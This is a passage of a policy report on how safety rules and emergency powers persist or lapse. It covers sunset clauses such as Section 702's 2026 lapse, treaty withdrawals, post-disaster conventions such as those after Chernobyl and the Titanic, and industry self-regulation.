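An expiry date can make a bill easier to pass, which Berman treats as a hidden cost but which could help someone trying to pass a safety rule. Suppose an expiry date raised a bill's chance of passing from 50 to 80 per cent. With the invented survival figures above, the chance of the rule existing in 20 years would rise from 41 to 51 per cent. But an expiry date would do little to help a bill that most legislators already support, as they often do after a disaster.

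British renewals have been even more cursory. The government usually renews a counterterrorism power by an order that both Houses must approve but cannot normally amend. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes several of the debates. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke on whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects. In 2006 thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering a five-year renewal of the system that had replaced those orders. One member, Richard Arkless, complained that nobody had told the committee how well the measures had worked.

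Expiry dates have sometimes worked as their supporters hoped. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act that was due to expire in 2015. Congress responded to the deadline with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline the dispute would probably have dragged on, possibly with the programme intact.

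The leaks had started that debate two years earlier. Lauenroth acknowledges that leaks, investigations and revelations of abuse usually start such debates, but argues that an approaching deadline makes people take them more seriously. *Lawfare*, a national security publication, ran five articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018 and 27 in 2023, when that surveillance law was about to expire. That is fairly weak evidence, because the FBI's misuse of the law was also in the news in 2023, and a specialist publication is a poor guide to what the general public was reading.

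### Section 702 at its 2026 deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an expiry date and kept one in every renewal.

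The first renewal, in 2012, changed little. The next two, in January 2018 and April 2024, added privacy protections, but neither won the two thirds needed to override a veto in either chamber. Lauenroth infers that a president might have blocked the protections had they been separate bills. This assumes the president would have vetoed them, but it is plausible that an agency facing the loss of a whole programme will accept limits it would otherwise fight.

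The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 renewal of Section 702 wrote the FBI's approval procedures for these searches into law, which made them harder to drop. But the bureau already had these procedures, so the renewal probably explains only part of the fall.

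The 2024 renewal expired in April 2026. Members of both parties insisted on a warrant requirement, and Congress passed a ten-day extension to allow more time (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). A later extension moved the deadline to 12 June.

By then the dispute had spread well beyond warrants. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, as acting head of national intelligence, and Democrats said they would not extend the law while he was in line for the job. Trump had urged Congress to pass a short extension but then made his support conditional on an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). The House voted against an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008 (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

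The surveillance continued because a transition clause in the law keeps any order already in force valid until its own end date. A special court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still hand over data and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so. In 2008 the same court held, under similar wording in an earlier surveillance law, that it could enforce directives issued before that law expired.

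Section 702 has thus formally lapsed while its work continues, whereas a hollowed-out agency still formally exists but no longer does its work. In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore it. Supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not decided whether to do so by 18 November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to act before the newly elected Congress takes over, and that Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms.

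### Why surveillance powers outlast safety rules

The executive branch uses surveillance powers, so it has a strong reason to seek their renewal. It also controls most of the information about how useful they are. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), but outsiders cannot check this figure. The chemical-plant rules, by contrast, imposed duties on private companies, so losing them took no powers away from the president or the army.

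It is also easier to blame legislators when a surveillance power lapses than when chemical plant rules do. Four days before the June deadline, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted the country's senior military officers on the danger to American forces. A legislator reading it could expect to be blamed in campaign advertisements after the next attack. Few voters would connect an explosion at a chemical plant with a missed renewal years earlier. The House had voted almost unanimously to extend the chemical plant rules, and the Senate never held a vote that an opponent could use against a senator.

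The transition clause weakened that threat in 2026. Privacy groups could correctly tell members of Congress that the surveillance would continue after the deadline, so refusing to renew the law carried little immediate danger. By preventing a sudden stop, the clause made a lapse more likely. If Congress has not acted by March, the pressure on it should be much greater then.

A rule's survival also depends partly on how badly its supporters need it. Chemical companies wanted their programme renewed, but a lapse did not stop them from operating and saved them some expense. Congress also responded to the 2001 attacks by agreeing in 2002 to share insurers' losses from terrorism. That programme lapsed at the end of 2014 after a single senator, Tom Coburn, held up its renewal. Property developers and their lenders depended on the insurance, and Congress restored the programme within two weeks.

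Deadlines also attract unrelated demands, because anyone who can block a renewal can ask for something in return. Paul has sought a provision on speech in return for renewing the cyber-threat law, and Trump sought his election bill. Whoever would mind a lapse least has the advantage. Legislators who want reform often have it when surveillance powers are up for renewal, and people who never liked the rule usually have it when a rule restrains an industry.

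### Whether laws made in a crisis should expire

Two American law professors have disagreed over whether financial laws passed after a crash should expire. Roberta Romano of Yale argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that they should, because legislators act before anyone properly understands what caused the crisis and tend to use proposals that advocates already had ready. She adds that even a sensible rule may become harmful as financial markets change, and that mistakes persist because American laws are hard to amend. She wants crisis legislation to include an expiry date that forces Congress to review it when more is known, and wants regulators to have more freedom to grant exemptions in the meantime.

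John Coffee of Columbia replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that investors are numerous and scattered, and usually lose to a financial industry that is always organised. A crisis briefly reverses this by making the public angry and giving ambitious politicians a cause. If the law has to pass again a few years later, when markets have recovered and few people are paying attention, the industry regains its advantage. Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain errors but thinks reform will rarely happen if legislators wait for a calmer time.

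Later financial regulation offers some support to each of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, required companies to pay for outside audits of their internal controls. Small companies found this expensive, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Congress can therefore correct a permanent law, but this correction took eight years. In 2018 Congress also loosened the Dodd-Frank Act, raising the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter supervision from 50 billion dollars in assets to 250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about 209 billion, failed in 2023. People still argue about whether the old rules would have saved it, but the industry clearly did not need an expiry date to get them loosened.

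The chemical-plant rules disappeared after attention had faded, as Coffee's account would suggest, but he was wrong about the cause, because the regulated companies were asking Congress to keep them. His explanation fits the oil spill tax better, since the companies that paid it gained from its expiry. Romano's remedy also failed at the chemical plants. The deadline was supposed to be an occasion to fix the programme's known overlaps and exemptions, but the responsible Senate committee held no hearings, and the useful parts expired along with the flawed ones.

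Surveillance law offers more support for Romano. The best-organised interest there is the government, while the people whose messages it collects are scattered and mostly don't know it is doing so. An expiry date gives their few defenders in Congress bargaining power that they would almost entirely lack under a permanent law. They have used it well when a scandal had already drawn attention to the problem, but much less well otherwise.

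The two arguments therefore apply to different kinds of law. An expiry date makes sense for an emergency power that officials will want to keep, because they can be relied on to ask for its renewal. Coffee's argument is stronger for rules that make an industry spend money to protect other people. Romano's worry about mistakes still applies to these rules, but a legislature can schedule a review to find them without making the law depend on a vote.

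In a 2025 executive order, the Trump administration told energy regulators to add conditional expiry dates to existing rules. The regulators can extend these dates by up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set 5 December 2026 as the date for a number of its rules, later withdrew part of that plan, and sent the White House a new version at the start of November. *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggests that the new version may extend some of the rules. The agency can renew a rule without asking Congress, which removes most of the veto points, but its leaders could also end many rules by doing nothing. A legislature that wants a safety standard to last should consider writing its essential requirements into the statute.

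### Choosing a design

A drafter has several alternatives to a simple expiry date. They differ mainly in what happens when the legislature fails to act.

| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Full sunset | The law ends | Emergency powers that officials will want renewed |
| Review clause | The law continues | Safety rules that cost an industry money |
| Staggered dates | One part ends at a time | Laws whose parts work independently |
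| Expiry with a fallback | A different rule takes over | Technical rules that will become outdated |
| Evidence required before a vote | Depends on the design it accompanies | Any law that comes up for renewal or review |

A rule with a review clause stays in force unless someone acts to change it, so veto points protect the rule. But officials can ignore the clause. In February 2025, CISA finished a draft assessment of the risks facing the chemical industry, but GAO found that the draft was on hold while the administration reconsidered the order that had called for it. The last completed assessment dates from 2015. No rule lapsed because of the delay, so officials had little reason to hurry.

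Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001 had a stronger review clause. It required a committee of senior political figures to examine the law within two years. Any provision the committee named would expire six months after its report unless both Houses had debated the report by then. The committee named the entire act, and Parliament held the debates. The clause forced the government to find time for a discussion without giving opponents a renewal bill to block. But it could not make ministers follow the committee's advice to replace indefinite detention quickly, and they kept it until after the country's highest court ruled against it in December 2004.

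Staggering the expiry dates of a law's parts makes losing the whole law much less likely. Suppose a law has five parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of renewal. If all five are renewed or dropped in a single vote, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the whole law. If they come up separately and the votes are independent, losing all five is almost impossible, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 23 per cent. Staggering is worthwhile only if the remaining parts still work. The chemical-plant standards would have been poorly suited to it because, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2023, they depended on one another. A plant that could not check its workers against the watchlist also had weaker control over who entered restricted areas or used its computers. Separate dates also create more deadlines to defend, each of which will probably attract less attention.

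A fallback rule that takes effect when a law expires can give people a reason to prevent a lapse they would otherwise welcome. When the surveillance court's last approval under Section 702 expires, the agencies will generally have to seek an individual court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, so they can't just switch to the older procedure. A safety law could instead put this pressure on the regulated industry. If detailed standards for chemical plants expired, for example, a simpler and stricter limit on how much of each chemical a plant could store might take effect. The industry would then have to help pass a renewal to get the more flexible rules back.

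The fallback has to be strict enough that the industry would rather renew the detailed rules, but not so strict that legislators will never let it take effect. From 2003, for example, Congress repeatedly postponed cuts in doctors' fees that a formula in the Medicare law required, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. The law should also include a transition period, so that companies and inspectors have time to change systems.

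Requiring evidence before a vote addresses the complaint that Arkless and others made in Parliament. The law could require an independent auditor to publish, about a year before the deadline, what inspectors had found, what compliance had cost and which requirements overlapped with other rules. It should also require the agency to preserve its records if the programme ends, since the chemical-plant records became unusable just when Congress might have wanted them to help decide whether to revive the programme.

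If a rule's survival depends on a review report, a hostile executive could end the rule by not producing the report. For a safety rule, the expiry date should therefore be postponed automatically until the report has appeared and legislators have had time to read it. For a surveillance power, the expiry date should stay fixed, because the agencies that want the power would otherwise gain by delaying the report.

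The chemical-plant rules and Section 702 both expired as members of Congress were leaving for a recess. A drafter who cannot avoid an expiry date should set it for the middle of a working session and add a single automatic extension of, say, six months. The first deadline should also not fall too early. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were in most danger at about five years old, so a five-year term would bring the rule up for renewal around the time the agency enforcing it was most vulnerable.

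## Treaties and international bodies

A government that drops a domestic safety rule has to answer to its own voters, courts and companies. If the rule is also in a treaty, other governments have reason to object too. States rarely leave treaties. On the available figures, a state is much less likely to leave a treaty in a given year than the US Congress is to close a federal agency. But a treaty can stay in force for decades without making anything safer, and in some countries one person can withdraw the country from a treaty.

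### How a treaty binds a later government

A state becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, which means formally telling the other parties that it accepts the terms, after getting any approval its own constitution requires. International law then obliges the state to keep the treaty even if its government changes, because the treaty binds the state rather than the particular government that ratified it.

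Few treaties have a court that can force a government to comply, so much depends on domestic law. In Britain, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal duties until Parliament passes an act to carry it out. American courts apply some treaties directly, but many others need a statute. Such a statute normally stays in force if the government later leaves the treaty, and repealing it means getting past separate veto points. A drafter who wants the protection of both treaty and statute should press for the statute when the state ratifies, while the subject still has people's attention.

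Most treaties say how a party may leave. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) reviews the model clauses that drafters use. Some let a state leave at any time, while others forbid withdrawal for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. The most common clause requires advance notice, and very few require reasons. Arms control treaties are an exception, since a departing state usually has to state that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it decides for itself whether they have.

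Helfer points out that easy exit encourages more states to join a treaty and may let them promise more, because they can leave if it turns out badly. But it also lets them leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. If exit is too hard, states may refuse to join or may break the treaty. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) around 1950, even though the WHO's constitution has no exit clause. They rejoined within a few years, and everyone agreed to treat the gap as a pause in participation.

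A notice period gives a new government the chance to cancel a withdrawal before it takes effect. In July 2020 the first Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the WHO, and Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office in January 2021. Donald Trump restarted the process on his first day back in office in 2025, and the notice period ended with three years of his term left. A one-year notice period can preserve American membership this way only if a president gives notice in the last year of a term and the successor disagrees.

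The remaining members of a treaty may also penalise a state that leaves. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* compares how remaining members and similar non-members treated the departing state in 222 cases where it was the first to leave a treaty. Over the seven years after the exit, members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer of the agreements that the departing state already belonged to, while non-members behaved much as before. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this is about 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 expected. The decline did not begin before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already worsening.

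Having fewer treaties is a modest penalty for leaving one, and a government that dislikes treaties may not mind it. The penalty is probably smaller still for many safety treaties. Schmidt found that leaving an economic or security agreement damaged cooperation on other subjects, while leaving an environmental or human rights agreement did not. When a state leaves a safety treaty, the harm to its neighbours is often a small increase in a remote risk, so the neighbours have less reason to retaliate.

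### Who can take a country out

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. Presidents have long claimed the power to withdraw on their own. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had that power. In practice, a president can withdraw alone from a treaty that may have needed 67 senators' votes to join. A later president who wants to rejoin may have to win 67 votes again, so the veto points that make a statute hard to repeal can make withdrawal from a treaty hard to reverse.

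US presidents often avoid the Senate by joining international agreements through an executive agreement, which is quicker but binds their successors even less. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again, all within ten years.

The US Congress can set conditions on withdrawal from treaties and international bodies. When it approved WHO membership in 1948, it required a year's notice before any withdrawal and payment of that year's dues. The administration gave the notice but left without paying everything it owed, and the WHO had no practical way to collect the money. In 2023 Congress went further and barred the president from leaving NATO without either a new act of Congress or the votes of two thirds of the Senate. No court has yet decided whether such a law is constitutional.

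Courts elsewhere have been more willing to intervene. South Africa's government announced in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked its notice after a South African court ruled that it needed parliament's approval first. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court held that ministers could not start leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that people held under domestic law. On that reasoning, a statute that gives people rights under a treaty can also limit who may withdraw the country from that treaty. A drafter should check a country's rules on exit before treating its ratification as a durable promise.

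### How often states leave treaties

Two researchers have each counted exits from treaties that states registered with the United Nations. Their totals are similar but imply very different exit rates.

| | Helfer | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1945–2004 | 1945–2010 |
| Ratifications | 32,021 | 74,255 |
| All recorded exits | 1,547 | 1,430 |
| Exits as a share of ratifications | 4.8% | 1.9% |
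| Unilateral exits only | Not separated | 572 (0.8%) |

The most important difference between Helfer and Schmidt is what they count as leaving a treaty. Helfer includes every formal denunciation, even when a foreign ministry was only clearing out dead agreements or replacing an old treaty with a new one. Schmidt includes only exits in which one state left while others remained bound. This excludes treaties that the parties ended together, such as the Warsaw Pact, and automatic exits. For example, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on child labour automatically leaves up to nine earlier agreements.

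The two also counted ratifications differently. Schmidt included other ways of becoming a party, such as accession and succession, which probably explains part of the larger total. The 0.8 per cent figure is the better guide to whether governments will abandon a safety treaty, because replacing a treaty with a stronger one should not count as a failure.

The exit figure is a share of all ratifications, not a yearly rate. If the average ratification in the data had been in force for 20 years, the exit rate would be about 0.04 per cent a year, roughly a ninetieth of the 3.6 per cent at which American agencies closed. A treaty with 25 members would then have about a 1 per cent chance each year of losing one of them. But exits were concentrated in a few treaties, and all 572 came from 222 treaties, about 9 per cent of the total.

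Older treaties have lost members more often. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had been denounced by at least one state by the end of 2004, compared with 3.5 per cent of all post-war treaties. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but older treaties, like older agencies, have also had more time to fail.

All these figures measure only formal survival, so they exclude states that stop complying without giving notice of withdrawal. If a treaty is weakly enforced, that may be easier than withdrawing formally.

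### How international organisations lose members

Many treaties create an organisation with its own staff and meetings. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits from 534 such bodies since 1914. About four fifths were withdrawals and the rest suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 average between three and four a year worldwide, and the rate had not been rising.

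They describe withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A state whose preferences have diverged from the other members' can't get its way by voting, so it threatens to leave. States that are losing power do this more, because they expect to have less leverage later. Nationalist or populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. About 90 per cent of threats did not end in withdrawal, sometimes because the state got what it wanted. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained better terms on the cost of foreign parcels, and stayed.

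States that leave international organizations often rejoin. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, put the share at 40 per cent, and their later work puts it at about half. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and returned twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. But its first absence lasted almost two decades, which would be a long time for a safety body to go without a major member.

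The 2024 study also examined whether withdrawals cause international organisations to end. It followed 532 bodies from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 ended, meaning that they stopped meeting, lost their secretariat or fell below three members. On average, neither a withdrawal nor the number of states leaving had a detectable effect on this risk. However, the published coefficient implies that the departure of a founding member multiplied the risk of the organisation ending in the following year by about five, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20.

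Some of those founders were leaving bodies that had already failed. The United States and Brazil, for example, left the International Tin Council in 1982, when demand for tin was collapsing and the council could not hold up prices whether or not they were members.

The study also reports that bodies lasted longer after an economically powerful member left. This result is weaker than it looks because the estimated risk of death is effectively zero, which usually means that no body in the sample died in the year after such a departure. Over a longer period, five of the 51 bodies that lost a powerful member died. The evidence suggests that organisations usually survive losing a powerful member, but it does not show that the loss is good for them.

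Institutions that survive can also be badly weakened. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examines 115 occasions between 1945 and 2020 when the United States left a multilateral institution, stopped funding it or abandoned an agreement it had signed. In 35 per cent of them, the institution later decayed, losing members, money, compliance or regular meetings. Organisations avoided decay in 80 per cent of cases, but plain agreements in only 55 per cent. This supports giving an AI safety treaty a permanent secretariat, although states may give secretariats mainly to the treaties they value most. Institutions also did better if they had strong powers and other powerful members, and worse if the United States was indispensable to solving the problem, as it would be for most proposed treaties on advanced AI.

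### The American withdrawals of 2026

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 (Good Authority, *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, 2026). It was a founder and the largest contributor. The WHO will probably survive because it has more than 190 other members, whereas several of the bodies that collapsed after losing a founder were small groups of producers or neighbouring countries.

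The World Health Organization cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, to 4.2 billion dollars, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. It also lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. Other governments also reduced their contributions, so the American exit only partly explains these cuts. China promised an extra 500 million dollars over five years, but 林 reports no record of payment after 17 months. China now owes the largest share of compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

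Two weeks before the United States left the WHO, Trump announced that the country would withdraw from 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of formal intergovernmental organisations on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, out of about 90 to which the country belongs. Others are funds, forums or UN offices, and a few, such as the UN University, have no member states. The number is unprecedented and equals more than a sixth of withdrawals by all countries in the preceding century, but the comparison is misleading because most of the 66 would not have counted as international organisations in the historical data.

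The announcement matters more than its short list of formal organisations suggests, because it also covered the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate approved in 1992. If a president acting alone can withdraw from that treaty, Senate approval does little to protect a safety treaty from a later president who opposes it.

Some of these exits may never take effect, and a later president may reverse others, though returning may become politically harder. In a survey that Good Authority describes, Republican support for the Paris agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower after Trump announced the second American exit than before. A leader's supporters seem to take withdrawal as evidence that the agreement was not worth much. In Argentina, news of the American exit had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, which fits the general finding that one departure rarely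 leads to many others.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout. Governments responded with two treaties under the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. One requires a state to notify others promptly of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect their safety, and the other sets out how states ask for help and provide it. Negotiators finished both drafts that summer, states adopted them in September, and the notification convention came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

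That speed was possible because the treaties required so little of states. Neither requires anyone to make a reactor safer. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and for other accidents, the state where the accident happened judges whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that most likely came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there. The levels were low, so it is debatable whether Russia had a duty to report, but nobody could compel it to settle the question.

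Rules about the reactors themselves took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996. It requires them to have a licensing system, review their plants and separate the regulator from anyone promoting nuclear power. It sets no detailed technical standards and has no penalties. Every three years, each party reports on its own performance, and the other parties question it at a meeting.

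Japan joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s. Despite more than a decade of reports and meetings under the convention, it kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required owners to upgrade old plants to limit the spread of radiation after an accident. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 a conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

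| Treaty | Time from disaster to adoption | Time from disaster to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Notification convention (Chernobyl) | 5 months | 6 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (Chernobyl) | 8 years | 10½ years |
| First Safety of Life at Sea convention (*Titanic*) | 21 months | Never |
| WHO pandemic agreement (Covid-19) | 5 years | Not yet |

### Safety at sea and tacit acceptance

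The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Thirteen countries met in London the following year and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in January 1914. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a continuous radio watch, and it provided for a patrol to warn ships of icebergs in the North Atlantic. The First World War prevented the convention from coming into force, although several countries adopted parts of it in their own laws. A second version came into force only in 1933. The ice patrol began work before either version came into force and still operates. The US Coast Guard runs it, and other shipping nations share the cost.

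SOLAS then had trouble keeping up with changes in shipping. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed formal acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments agreed on several sets of amendments from 1966 onwards, but none received enough acceptances to come into force. Few governments strongly opposed them, but most had not yet completed the paperwork.

The version of 1974, which is still in use, reversed the default through a procedure called tacit acceptance. It works in three steps:

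1. The safety committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's parties present and voting.
2. Governments then have a fixed period, normally two years and never less than one, in which to object.
3. The amendment takes effect six months later unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

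Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 85 accept an amendment, 5 object and 60 never reply. Under the old procedure the amendment fails, because it needed 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because blocking it on numbers alone would have taken 51 objections. Governments' inaction therefore helps to update a rule under this procedure, unlike an expiry date, which ends a rule if legislators do not act.

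In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Governments adopted new requirements in April 1988, including warning lights on the bridge to show whether the doors are shut, and these became binding in October 1989. The port security rules that followed the attacks of September 2001 took effect less than three years after the attacks. Both sets of rules were added to an existing treaty, which is much faster than negotiating a new one.

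The procedure covers only the technical annex, not the treaty's main articles. A government that objects in time does not have to apply the amendment, and because a few countries register a large share of the world's ships, a small group of them could in theory block an amendment. National parliaments have very little say over rules that will bind their citizens. An amendment that binds a state internationally may not yet bind its shipowners. A domestic statute that copies the treaty's text will preserve the old version, so it is better for the statute to refer to the treaty as amended from time to time.

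### The pandemic agreement

The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, the latest large post-disaster treaty, on 20 May 2025. It goes further than earlier ones in postponing the hardest issue, which is how states will share pathogens. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any state. States cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about pathogen sharing, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

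The annex would contain the main bargain. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside about a fifth of their production for the WHO to distribute, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they hand over samples, while countries with large drug industries are wary of imposing such guarantees.

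Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their first deadline, the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that talks in September did not produce consensus on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a country must do on detecting one, or which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan, who writes for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, also reports that some delegations saw no reason to hurry. One of the people who shaped the agreement was instead worried about losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, WHO members restated their aim to finish by the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic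 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the agreement may have been possible only because the United States had left the talks. That could be true of the main text, but the annex is still unfinished without the United States, which was evidently not the only obstacle. By May 2027 more than seven years will have passed since the WHO declared Covid-19 a pandemic. Adopting the general text first kept the project going but left the demanding commitments until public attention had faded.

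### Whether treaties last because they ask little

The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because they mostly promise to do what they would have done anyway. If so, a low exit rate does not show that a treaty changed what states do. The Chernobyl conventions fit this argument well.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that international organisations with tough enforcement did not lose more members than others. In their 2024 article, they acknowledge that the research is divided, with one study finding more withdrawals from bodies with greater authority and another finding no relationship. Even a clear answer would not show whether strictness itself drives members away, because powerful bodies such as the European Union also give their members more to lose by leaving.

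Particular cases suggest that demanding rules drive out the states they burden most. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2019. Most members stayed, but they were mainly states that did not hunt whales. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. An average exit rate combines such states with many others that membership does not burden.

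Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies in 2022 and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature they found that seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective. States choose which treaties to join, so the studies could not always separate a treaty's effect from the intentions of its members. That problem would usually make treaties look more effective than they are.

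A more encouraging example comes from shipping, where a 1994 study by Ronald Mitchell compared two kinds of rule against oil pollution from tankers. Limits on how much oil a crew could discharge at sea had little effect because violations were hard to detect. But nearly all owners complied with rules that required tankers to carry particular equipment, even though it was expensive. Inspectors could check for the equipment in port, classification societies would not certify a ship without it, insurers would not cover one, and ports could detain one.

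Under SOLAS, a port can inspect a foreign ship and hold it until the owner fixes serious defects. Parties to the treaty's 1978 protocol also agreed to give ships from non-member countries no more favourable treatment. Leaving would therefore gain a country's shipowners little, since they would still have to meet the standards in most of the ports they use. The treaty keeps its members despite its demanding standards because foreign ports apply them even if a ship's own government loses interest.

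## Industry bodies that police their own members

Insurers and foreign ports make many shipowners follow safety rules that their own governments might not enforce. Companies in some industries have gone further and set up a self-regulatory body. Legislators who lose interest cannot abolish such a body or cut its budget, but the companies that pay for it can weaken it and usually have reasons to.

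### Why companies police each other

A serious accident at one company can hurt its competitors. Customers, investors and officials often can't tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so they treat them all as dangerous. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) give the example of Superfund, for which Congress taxed chemical producers in general because it could not establish which of them had filled the toxic dumps.

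Barnett and King used share prices to measure this shared harm. For 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, they compared how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days with the movement expected from the wider market. Before the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, or 110 million dollars for a company worth 10 billion. It became negligible once the American industry had started Responsible Care, its self-regulatory programme. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained this change, but the time since the leak did not account for it.

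Nuclear operators drew the same conclusion after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and they set up an industry body. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

Companies also hope to prevent new laws. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a few poor performers can lead to regulation of a whole industry. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought unsafe. Companies are therefore most willing to accept an industry body that polices them soon after a disaster.

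### Free riding

Suppose 20 companies could each spend 10 million dollars a year on safer equipment. Each company that does so lowers the yearly chance of a major accident in the industry by a tenth of a percentage point, and such an accident would cost every company 2 billion dollars. One company's spending is worth 2 million dollars a year to itself and 40 million to the industry as a whole. If all 20 buy the equipment, each spends 10 million dollars a year and gets a benefit worth 40 million. But any one of them would be 8 million dollars a year better off if it stopped paying while the other 19 continued, which economists call free riding.

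King and Lenox suggest that a firm as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining makes sense even if others cheat. In the example, a company that stood to lose more than 10 billion dollars would buy the equipment even without an agreement.

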